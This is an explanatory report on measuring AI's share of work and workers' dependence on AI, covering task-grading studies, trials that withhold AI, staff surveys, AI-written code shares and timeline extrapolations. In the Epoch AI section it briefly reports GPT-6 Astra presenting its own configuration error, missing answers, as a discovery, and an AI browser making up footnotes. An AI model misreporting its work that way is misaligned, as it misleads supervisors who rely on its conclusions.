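An answer needs a 7 to count as usable without edits. A 7 means minimally sufficient, an 8 means as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means better. Across all models and tasks, the results were:

| Standard | Share of answers that met it |
|---|---|
| Usable without edits | 60% |
| At least average-worker quality | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker | 27% |

Changing only the standard can therefore lower the result from 60% to 27%. Success rates fell only slightly with task length, by about 7 percentage points for a task that takes people ten times as long.

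The 60% is an average over good and bad models, some of them small or dating from 2023. The leading models did better. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, their success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, when the data end. But even the leading models reached 80% only on tasks that take people about five minutes or less.

The overall average seems fairly stable. It was also 60% in the first version, which Mertens and colleagues published in March 2026 with about 17,000 ratings. Results for individual groups of occupations changed more, with legal work rising from 47% to 49.8% and installation, maintenance and repair falling from 73% to 69%.

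Legal work has the lowest success rate of the 22 groups, and installation, maintenance and repair the highest. The sample leaves out purely physical tasks, so for mechanics it consists of things like written reports, and their high success rate doesn't mean that AI is closer to replacing them than lawyers. If half of an occupation's tasks were in the sample and AI succeeded on 60% of those, it could do 30% of the occupation's tasks, assuming it could do none of the others.

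The 60% figure may also be too high even for desk work. The prompts contained all the information the model needed, whereas an employee usually has to find it. The method largely excluded tasks that depend on opening files, using software or going back and forth with colleagues. The models were told to answer in at most 700 words. Mertens and colleagues argue that this cap rarely mattered, because 84% of answers were under 600 words. But the tasks in computing and mathematics took people 20 hours on average, and few programmers or statisticians would expect to deliver that much work in 600 words, so the raters may have been judging only an outline of it.

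### Tasks, hours and pay

Most of these studies count every task equally. Suppose an accountant spends 25 hours a week on one task and 10, 4 and 1 hours on three others. An AI that can do only the three shorter tasks can do 75% of the accountant's tasks, but those tasks take up only 37.5% of the accountant's hours.

The published results of Mertens and colleagues allow a rough check of how much this matters. Weighting each group of occupations by the average length of its tasks lowers the overall success rate from 60% to about 58%, because the tasks of engineers, managers and programmers take longer and AI succeeds at them less often. A two-point difference could determine whether AI meets a 90% threshold. A proper correction would require data on how often people do each task, how long it takes, and how many people work in each occupation. Weighting by pay would also require data on wages.

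Few of the tests limit how much the AI may spend. Kan and colleagues say that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Tests that ignore price therefore cannot show whether an AI meets a criterion that includes a cost limit.

### Close-up: Epoch AI's own staff

Epoch AI has tested AI on its employees' work three times. In February 2026 the researcher Anson Ho gave AI three tasks from his own job, and it failed at all of them. Claude Code, a programming agent, rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of its numbers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article and revised it after about forty comments, but Ho still thought starting again would be easier. ChatGPT Atlas, an AI web browser, copied an article to the newsletter's website but made up the footnotes.

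In October, Hong and colleagues published a larger test of six models. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the test had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help. Hong and colleagues scored the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet.

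Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but their work on every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected if a person had handed it in. AI's share of the work was therefore about two-thirds when measured by requirements met, but zero when measured by tasks finished.

Both results can be true because a task is usually finished only when every requirement is met. If a task has ten requirements and AI meets each one independently 65% of the time, it meets all ten in about 1% of attempts. If it met each one 95% of the time, it would finish about 60% of tasks, and at 99% it would finish about 90%. Real requirements are not independent, but this example shows how the share of finished work can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

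Some of the failures would also take a lot of work to find. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models. A supervisor who read only the conclusions might not have noticed the mistake.

The MIT study would have suggested a quite different result for Epoch AI's staff, who are mostly researchers, programmers and designers. In the three groups of occupations closest to theirs, the success rate was between 55% and 57%, with much older models. Here are the figures side by side, with two others for research work.

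| Source | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, science occupations | Answer usable without edits | 54.8% |
| Mertens and colleagues, computing and mathematics | Answer usable without edits | 55.6% |
| Hong and colleagues, by requirement | Requirement met | 65% |
| Hong and colleagues, by task | Whole task up to an employee's standard | 0 of 11 |
| OpenAI, research tasks of two to four hours | Task completed without human help | 46% |
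| Epoch AI, test of inventing a training method | Share of the human-made improvement achieved | At most 15% |

The OpenAI figure comes from *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Rates within the company range from 79% for checking on training runs to about 25% for complex programming of the systems that run its models. Owen and Bye (2026) give the last figure in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, where agents had to find a new technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen.

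The gap between 55% and zero exists partly because "minimally sufficient" for an imagined manager is a lower standard than publishable by Epoch AI, and partly because Epoch AI's tasks required the model to gather context and use tools. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* calls this quality "messiness", meaning that instructions are ambiguous and circumstances change.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured share. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 could do it on the first try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. Adding it back to the other 11 would raise the share of finished tasks from zero to about 8%. Removing tasks AI has mastered keeps a test difficult, but the score can then no longer be used as a measure of the share of work AI does. A basket of tasks fixed in a base year would have kept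 the chart task.

Eleven tasks is also a very small sample. If the tasks were chosen at random from Epoch AI's work, AI could be able to finish as much as 24% of that work, and a score of zero out of 11 would still not be surprising. The finding has held for newer models, though. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's general ability index.

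Ho thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do the hardest of his three tasks by late 2028 or early 2029. He doesn't expect to lose his job then, because the job would consist of different tasks. For example, when AI can write good questions for Epoch AI's podcast, the staff will still have to think of follow-up questions during the recording.

### What employment figures can show

If AI were doing a large share of work, the effect might be visible in the number of jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November study of American white-collar employment by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and RAISE US. The country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.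 The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and AI is a possible cause, according to the study.

This is the most striking sign so far that office work has changed, but it is weak evidence about AI's share of that work. The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The decline also began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few companies could have replaced anyone with AI, so other causes must explain at least the beginning. Higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom are obvious candidates.

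An absence of job losses would not show that AI does little work either. AI can take over tasks without job losses if employers give staff other work or if lower prices increase demand. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers in shrinking occupations may need new jobs over the next decade. Their range is 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast automation spreads and how it affects demand for labour. They still think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. New kinds of job are hard to see in official figures, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* (2026) argues, so those figures may show the losses sooner than the gains.

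### Which measurement fits which criterion

| Criterion | Measurement that could settle it | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|
| AI *could do* a given share of tasks | Graded samples from a base-year basket | Weights for hours or pay, and tasks that need files, software or colleagues |
| AI *could do* a given share of jobs | Trials of whole jobs at many employers | Almost everything beyond Epoch AI's 11 tasks |
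| People *use* AI in a given share of working hours | Worker surveys that ask about hours | Hidden or unnoticed use |
| AI *does* a given share of work | Employers' records of output accepted without repair | Public records from ordinary employers |

The last row is the hardest to fill, although it is what many people mean when they ask how much work AI does. Usage logs record workers' conversations with AI but not their later corrections to its output, and workers may not remember how much they corrected. An employer could find out by randomly sampling finished tasks and checking which parts AI did and which parts the worker did. With 200 tasks, the result would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points. Repeating this at a few hundred employers chosen to represent the whole economy would give a national figure.

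The method of Mertens and colleagues comes closest to being adequate for criteria about what AI could do, because it starts from a list of tasks that covers nearly all occupations. A forecaster could fix the 2024 version of the list as the basket, add the tasks that the screening removed, and count those as failures until AI does them. The raters would also have to see complete pieces of work instead of short answers, which would cost far more per task. Epoch AI puts the cost of the human work on GDPval's 1,320 tasks at about $700,000, based on seven hours of expert time per task at $75 an hour. At the same rate, 6,648 tasks would cost about $3.5 million, excluding grading.

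## Measuring how far jobs depend on AI

Measuring how far a job depends on AI requires comparing the work staff did with AI to the work they would have done over the same period without it. An employer can count the hours in which staff use AI but can't observe what they would have done without it. Researchers have estimated this by barring some workers from using AI, asking people to imagine working without it, inferring it from records, and studying bans and outages. For broadly similar technical work, their estimates of uplift (*u*) range from about 1.04 to 4. By the formula loss = 1 − 1/*u*, losing AI would reduce output by 4% to 75%.

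### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Estimates vary partly because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks easier. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates three quantities: the uplift on the tasks people did before AI, the uplift on the tasks they choose now, and the uplift in the value of what they produce.

Suppose a programmer works eight hours a day. A document takes one hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. If the value of a day's work is √(documents × code changes), the programmer does best by spending half the day on each. This yields 4 documents and 0.8 code changes without AI, and 4 of each with it.

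| Measure | Calculation | Uplift | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | The old 8-hour day now takes 4.8 hours | 1.67 | 40% |
| Value | √16 ÷ √3.2 | 2.24 | 55% |
| New tasks | Today's 8-hour day would take 24 hours without AI | 3 | 67% |

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, derive this ordering from a general model in which people divide a fixed amount of time among tasks. The old-task figure is the lowest because it leaves out the benefit of moving time to tasks that AI has made faster. The new-task figure is the highest because it is calculated as if people without AI would do today's tasks by hand, including some they would never have attempted. The ordering can fail if people misjudge how much AI speeds up each task.

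A removal test needs to measure how much AI increases the value of what people produce. A programmer who lost AI would go back to something like the old mix of tasks rather than work 24-hour days to reproduce the current output. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it take so little effort. An AI might save 20 hours on such a task, but if nobody would have spent those 20 hours, losing the AI means losing only the value of the result.

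### Trials that forbid AI at random

The cleanest way to observe work without AI is to forbid it at random. METR did this in a trial in the first half of 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the trial's abstract. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had known for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which implies that the developers would have produced more without it.

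A second trial with newer tools began in August 2025 and included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that, across more than 800 tasks, AI cut the time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, or uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

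A single withheld task can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, an uplift of 1.9. If the developer withholds that last task, the measured uplift falls to 1. METR thinks the problem affects only a minority of developers and tasks, but that minority includes the developers who depend on AI most.

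The trial had other weaknesses. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and had trouble saying how long the task had taken.

Experimenters can assign tasks so that people don't pick convenient ones. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang assigned 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and gave half of them access to ChatGPT. Average time fell by 40% with access, an uplift of 1.67. But this early experiment covers only the assigned tasks. If such writing takes up a quarter of someone's job, the same saving cuts the time for the whole job by 10%.

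### Asking staff and experts

Surveys give higher figures. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that technical staff estimated their productivity uplift compared with having no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later added that the poll covered 130 people on its research teams and asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower.

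A question about work that people would have done anyway is about old tasks. If the staff answered it accurately, 4 would be a lower bound on the uplift in value. But many of them probably thought of what they had just done with AI and imagined doing it by hand, which gives the figure for new tasks.

To separate speed from value, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median reported uplift was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for the three questions about value. For two of the value questions, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

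METR's employees gave the lowest value estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had given at least two value estimates of 10 or more. It could inspect the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

In the same survey, the median respondent was willing to give up 29% of salary to keep AI for one month. This seems consistent with a substantial loss of output without AI, but METR considers it weak evidence because it used an AI model to estimate salaries, some respondents offered more than their entire pay, and employers receive most of the benefit rather than workers.

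Ryan Greenblatt comes closer to measuring dependence in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt, a researcher there, asks how much faster a company's staff would have to work at everything, including meetings, for the company not to mind losing all its AI. For Anthropic in April 2026, Greenblatt's low-confidence guess was about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. The figure had apparently risen slightly by August, since Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, cite a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7 for all AI research labour. Kokotajlo put the uplift for coding alone at 2.

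These uplifts are in staff productivity. Research progress speeds up less because computing power also limits it. Greenblatt calculates that a staff uplift of 4 would speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.75, so removing the AI would reduce staff productivity by 75% but the rate of progress by 43%. Anthropic agrees that the speedup in progress is below 2 but thinks reaching 2 would take a staff uplift of roughly 40, about ten times the one it observed. Greenblatt estimates that it would take a staff uplift of about 5.

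### Working backwards from records

Researchers can use transcripts from AI agents to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts that seven METR staff produced with Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of the work, and METR divided this by the time the staff had spent. Individual staff members' ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

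METR treats these as soft upper bounds. The AI judge usually gave longer time estimates than people did for the same work, and the sample leaves out everything people did without Claude Code. If someone spends four hours on coding with a ratio of 4 and four hours in meetings, the day would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, which lowers the ratio from 4 to 2.5. That figure still measures uplift on new tasks. If the same person's day before AI also consisted of four hours of coding and four of meetings, that day would now take 1 + 4 = 5 hours, an uplift of 8 / 5 = 1.6.

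Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI agents. Suppose that research needs both code and other work, that coding took up a fraction β of the time before AI, and that code output rose by a factor *M*. In the simplest economic model, the uplift in value is:

*U* = *M*^β

With β = 0.5 and *M* = 8, *U* is √8, or about 2.8. This value barely depends on how easily code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers must have moved time out of coding, so AI must have sped up coding even more for them to produce eight times as much code. The two effects nearly cancel when *M* is close to 8, and *U* stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for a wide range of assumptions.

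The estimate depends much more on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. After correcting for that and assuming that AI helps less with important code, Kwa gets an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's overall central estimate is 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

Evidence from other companies suggests that extra code is often held up in review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output or employment because code review became a bottleneck. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French press article on the study, reports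 49% longer review times and nearly twice as many requests for revisions. Its headline goes further than the study by describing the gains as cancelled out entirely. Without AI, a firm with this bottleneck would lose less finished software than its gain in coding speed suggests.

### Bans and outages

Italy came closest to a national removal test in spring 2023, when a regulator's order cut off ChatGPT for about four weeks. Because the ban was sudden and nationwide, researchers could compare Italians with people elsewhere. The ban had no systematic effect on the total output of experienced programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and only small negative effects on their routine work.

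Share prices suggest a larger effect. WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes a study that compared the stock market value of Italian firms in different industries during the ban, and reports that the ban hurt firms' productivity. But share prices reflect what investors expect. An investor who feared a long ban, or stricter regulation of other technology, would have valued a firm less even if its staff had been just as productive that month.

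The ban is a poor guide to how far jobs depend on AI in 2026, because it came only months after ChatGPT's release, when few jobs had been rebuilt around the chatbot, and it removed only one AI service. It is still useful as a study design, because nobody could volunteer for it or withhold tasks from it.

Outages offer smaller experiments of the same kind. *Generative AI at work*, a set of teaching notes on a study by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, describes 5,172 customer-support workers whose AI suggested replies to customers. The study has data on over three million chats and examines those that took place while the AI was down. Comparing these chats with the same workers' performance before they had AI can show whether they learned from it. Workers who have learned good answers from the AI keep part of the gain when it fails, so the drop in performance during an outage understates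 what the AI has contributed but is a fair estimate of what they would lose that day.

Most outages are too short and too narrow for researchers to measure much more than that. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* quotes an argument that users will prefer a slightly weaker AI that is online 99.9% of the time. A service that reliable is down for less than nine hours a year, and during those hours many users can switch to a competitor's product.

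### Why the estimates run from 1.04 to 4

| Evidence | Work covered | Uplift | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR trial, early 2025 | Chosen open-source tasks | 0.84 | None (output rises 19%) |
| METR trial, late 2025, new developers | Chosen open-source tasks | 1.04 | 4% |
| METR trial, late 2025, returning developers | Chosen open-source tasks | 1.22 | 18% |
| METR survey, value | All technical work | 1.4 to 2 | 29% to 50% |
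| Greenblatt, April 2026 | All work of Anthropic's staff | 1.55 | 35% |
| Kwa | Anthropic researchers' work | 2.5 | 60% |
| METR survey, speed | Tasks done with AI available | 3 | 67% |
| Anthropic staff survey | Projects staff would have done anyway | 4 | 75% |

Some of the difference is real, because Mythos Preview was a much stronger model than the tools of late 2025 and Anthropic's staff know how to use it. Differences in method also widen the gap.

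AI enthusiasts drop out of a trial that takes AI away, but they may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and respondents who used AI more reported larger gains. The tasks also differ, because developers kept the tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, while transcripts contain almost only such tasks. Trials that assign one task at a time also do not measure the benefit of running several agents at once. The METR employee with the highest time savings ran more than two at once on average.

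People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's early trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them slower, so they overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.4 (1.2 ÷ 0.84). If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, their reported uplift of 4 would fall to about 2.8. Their error may be a different size, but it would have to be far larger to explain the whole gap between 4 and 1.04.

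Work that people do only because AI is cheap accounts for much of the rest. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. Epoch AI similarly writes that OpenAI's programmers "would build less, or build differently" without AI. In METR's own survey, the median was 3 when respondents estimated speed, but between 1.4 and 2 when they estimated value.

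The most defensible estimate is that AI multiplied the value of work by 1.5 to 2.5 for technical staff who used it heavily in spring 2026. Removing AI would then have cut their output by 33% to 60%. Newer models have probably raised both figures. None of this evidence covers nurses, teachers or most office staff.

### What a share of AI-written code implies

Companies report the share of their code that AI writes much more often than they report uplift. It is tempting to read an 80% share as an 80% loss if the AI disappeared, but coding is only part of a programmer's job. Suppose it takes 40 hours out of every 100, and AI takes over 80% of it at no cost in time:

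- Other work still takes 60 hours.
- The remaining coding takes 8 hours.
- The job now takes 68 hours, an uplift of 100 ÷ 68 = 1.47.
- Without AI, output falls by 1 − 0.68 = 32%.

If instructing the AI and checking its code takes up a quarter of the 32 hours saved, the job takes 76 hours and the loss is 24%. Even if AI wrote all the code without taking up any human time, the loss on this measure could not exceed 40%.

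The 32% figure measures the loss on old tasks. Because AI has made coding five times as fast in this example, the programmer may decide to do more of it. In Kwa's simplest model, programmers keep spending 40% of their time on code and produce five times as much. Value then rises by a factor of 5^0.4 = 1.9, and the loss is 47%. Reproducing all of the new output by hand would take 2.6 times as long, which gives a loss of 62%. Even the highest of the three figures is well below 80%.

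The 40% must also be a figure from before AI. Wiblin points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* that coding takes up less of AI researchers' time as it becomes automated. In the example, it falls from 40% of the job to 8 hours out of 68, or 12%. Multiplying that 12% by the 80% share would give a loss of 9% instead of the correct 32%.

The share of code written by AI at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. If coding were 40% of the job and the AI's code took no human time, the loss on old tasks would have risen from 10% to 30%. However, human developers review the code, which takes some of their time.

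Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, when the company was merging about eight times as much code per engineer as in 2024. Twenty percent of that output would be 1.6 times the 2024 amount, so the code not credited to Claude may have grown. People may still be writing less than before, because some of that code is automatically generated and some is Claude's work that the company failed to trace. The 80% share alone is therefore not enough to tell whether AI has replaced the old coding or added new code on top of it.

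Part of that new code is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so without Claude, Anthropic would have lost the benefit of the fixes but not four years of anyone's work.

A company can depend heavily on AI even when people are involved in most of its work. Suppose that AI writes most of a company's code, but 88% of code changes still need a person to steer or contribute, for example by describing the change that AI then writes. The 88% is evidence of how much the company needs those people, since the changes would stop or get worse without them. Removing the AI could still affect far more than the other 12%. An engineer who steered an agent for five minutes and one who wrote half the change both count towards the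 88%, but they would lose very different amounts of time without AI.

The same caution applies outside software. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that Claude could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for tasks that account for 11% of wages, and that it saved 80% of the time when they used it. If those savings applied to every instance of the tasks and people kept doing the same mix of tasks, total working time would fall by 0.11 × 0.8, or about 9%. METR suspects that even this kind of calculation is too generous. A translator may use Claude for the paragraphs it handles well and translate the rest by hand, in which case the 80% saving applies to only part of the task.

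### How dependence grows without better AI

The loss from removing AI can increase even if the AI stays the same, because people and firms adapt to having it. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic found concerns about collaboration, mentoring and maintaining technical expertise.

Suppose the programmers in the example above have stopped practising and take a third longer to write code by hand. Their coding takes 53 hours without AI instead of 40, and the whole job takes 113 hours. Output without AI falls to 68 ÷ 113, or 60% of its current level. The loss from removing AI rises from 32% to 40%, although the AI has not changed.

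Unfilled posts make it harder to return to the old level of output. A firm with 100 programmers could use an uplift of 1.47 to produce 47% more, or it could leave posts unfilled until 68 programmers produced what 100 used to. In both cases, losing AI reduces current output by 32% if everyone's skills are intact. But the firm that kept its staff falls back to its old output, while the smaller one falls to 68% of it. If the programmers' skills have also declined, the smaller firm can produce only 60% of its old output, and it will have to hire to recover. Hiring will be harder if other firms have also stopped training beginners.

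Teams also change how they share knowledge. Another Anthropic employee said people used to ask one another for small favours, such as help with a script, and now ask Claude. The work gets done faster, but colleagues learn less about each other's projects. If the AI disappeared, they would have to rebuild those connections as well as their skills. Dependence also involves habits and expectations. A developer in METR's late-2025 trial compared going back to unaided work with crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

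A study of a one-day outage can miss all of this, because people postpone the affected work. Non-coding tasks take 60 of the 68 hours in the example, so a programmer could spend the day on those and catch up on code later with almost no loss. After a few weeks the other work runs out, and the loss approaches 32% or more. If the withdrawal is permanent, the loss then shrinks, as it did for the ten translators, and the firm drops projects that only made sense with AI. Studies of a short outage and of a permanent withdrawal could therefore give very different answers and both be correct, and the loss may be greatest some weeks after the AI is withdrawn.

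### A design for one firm

A firm that wants a defensible figure has to take AI away from some of its staff for long enough that they can't simply postpone work. METR suggests shorter and more intensive experiments, and has also proposed really removing survey respondents' access for a month with some probability. An employer can go further than an outside researcher, because it can include whole teams instead of relying on volunteers. For a firm with 24 software teams, a suitable design would be:

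1. **Write down the question.** For example: "With the same staff, how much less valuable work would a team finish in four weeks without generative AI?" List the tools that count, including AI features inside ordinary software, and leave out spam filters and search engines.
2. **Randomise teams, not tasks.** Every team works for four weeks with AI and four weeks without it, in an order set by chance. Nobody can keep the most AI-friendly tasks out of the comparison, and a team can still run several agents at once when it has AI.
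3. **Let teams choose their work.** They should plan as they normally would for the tools they have. This captures the uplift in value, because teams without AI can drop tasks that are no longer worth doing.
4. **Score the value of finished work.** Managers from elsewhere in the firm rate what each team delivered, without knowing whether it had AI. They include later repairs by waiting eight weeks before the final rating. Lines of code don't count.
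5. **Report the weeks separately.** The first week mainly shows postponement and disruption, while the last two are closer to a lasting loss.
6. **Ask for predictions first.** Each worker estimates the loss beforehand. The gap between the estimates and the result can then correct the cheaper surveys that the firm runs in later years.

If a team's four-week output typically varies by 30% from its own average, the estimated loss across 24 teams has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a loss of 32% from one of 4% or 75%, but not from one of 40%. Repeating the two periods would reduce the margin to about 12 points. If the true loss is 32%, the firm loses about 31 team-weeks of output in a single round, or 2.5% of the teams' annual total.

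Teams without AI would still receive code and reviews from colleagues who have it, so the experiment measures the effect of one team losing AI, not the whole firm. Grouping teams that work on the same product and switching them together reduces this problem. Four weeks is also too short to measure the effects of retraining and hiring. To estimate those, the firm can time a sample of staff each year on the same set of tasks without AI, and record which posts it left empty because AI was doing the work.

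The parity test compares this loss with the loss from removing the people, so the firm would also have to give AI agents some of the same work without human help. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* argues for experiments that compare AI alone with teams of people and AI, which would also provide an estimate of what an extra hour of human labour is worth.

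## Calculating a date from trends

Calculating a date from a trend takes three numbers: the current level, the growth rate, and the level that counts as reaching the milestone. If a quantity is now 10, doubles every year and has to reach 80, the milestone is three years away. Forecasters usually have to guess at least one of these numbers.

The AI Futures Project publishes its guesses, so outsiders can redo its calculations. It updated its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. The first milestone they cover is the Automated Coder (AC), AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers. The two later milestones are the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

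### Three trends that could lead to AC

The project's computer model simulates the growth of effective compute, but nobody can observe how much of it AC requires. The forecasters therefore set the requirement by extending an observable trend to a level that they think corresponds to AC. By August they had three such trends, or anchors.

The first was METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI model completes successfully half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long human experts take to do it. The newsletter Understanding AI lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and every three months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo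 estimated that it was doubling every 4 months and Eli Lifland estimated every 4.5 months. Both had previously estimated 5.5 months.

The level for AC is much harder to choose, and Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to it. Kokotajlo at first required an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years. The AI Futures Project reported that he cut the task length to one year in April because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. The cut removes 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or about six months if each doubling takes four months.

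Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the curve. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or about 30 months at a steady 4 months each. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same growth takes about 22 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Data that stop at 12 hours are weak evidence for either curve. The 80% horizon is also shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is an eighth as long, it needs three more doublings to reach 2,000 hours, which adds a year at the steady rate.

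The second anchor is coding uplift at AI companies. Lifland and colleagues prefer it because they are less uncertain about the level of uplift that corresponds to AC. They mainly have to guess the current level, since measurements of uplift for technical work range from about 1.04 to 4.

The third anchor is the leading AI developer's annualized revenue. It has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the model extrapolates that relationship. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but the forecasters have to guess what the company's revenue will be when AC arrives. If revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year, as they expect, guessing a tenth of the correct figure makes the forecast date 14 to 17 months too early. Revenue also depends on factors other than the AI's ability, such as profit margins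 and how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simplest version of the model extrapolates the gain, uplift − 1, and assumes that it grows exponentially:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain (the uplift minus 1). The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so AC would arrive in about May 2028. The table changes only the starting uplift.

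| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Months | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's second trial of developers, as something like a lower bound. The figure of 4 is the average Anthropic's staff reported in April. Errors in measuring uplift could therefore move the date by more than two and a half years. The level for AC matters less, since using the full model's median-case value of 32 instead of 20 adds only three or four months.

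The doubling time is another large source of error. The uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. Part of the rise came from Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the company's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought growth was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, AC would arrive in November 2027.

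These surveys are weak evidence. METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic risk report criticised the report's staff survey for its sample size and framing, and cited research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Lifland and colleagues accept that staff probably exaggerate, but argue that the doubling time is still right unless the exaggeration has grown.

That reply works if staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, but not if they exaggerate their total speed. If both survey answers were 20% too high, the true uplifts would be 1.04 and 3.33, and the gain would have grown 56-fold instead of twelvefold. The early answer is so close to 1 that a small error in it changes the trend a lot.

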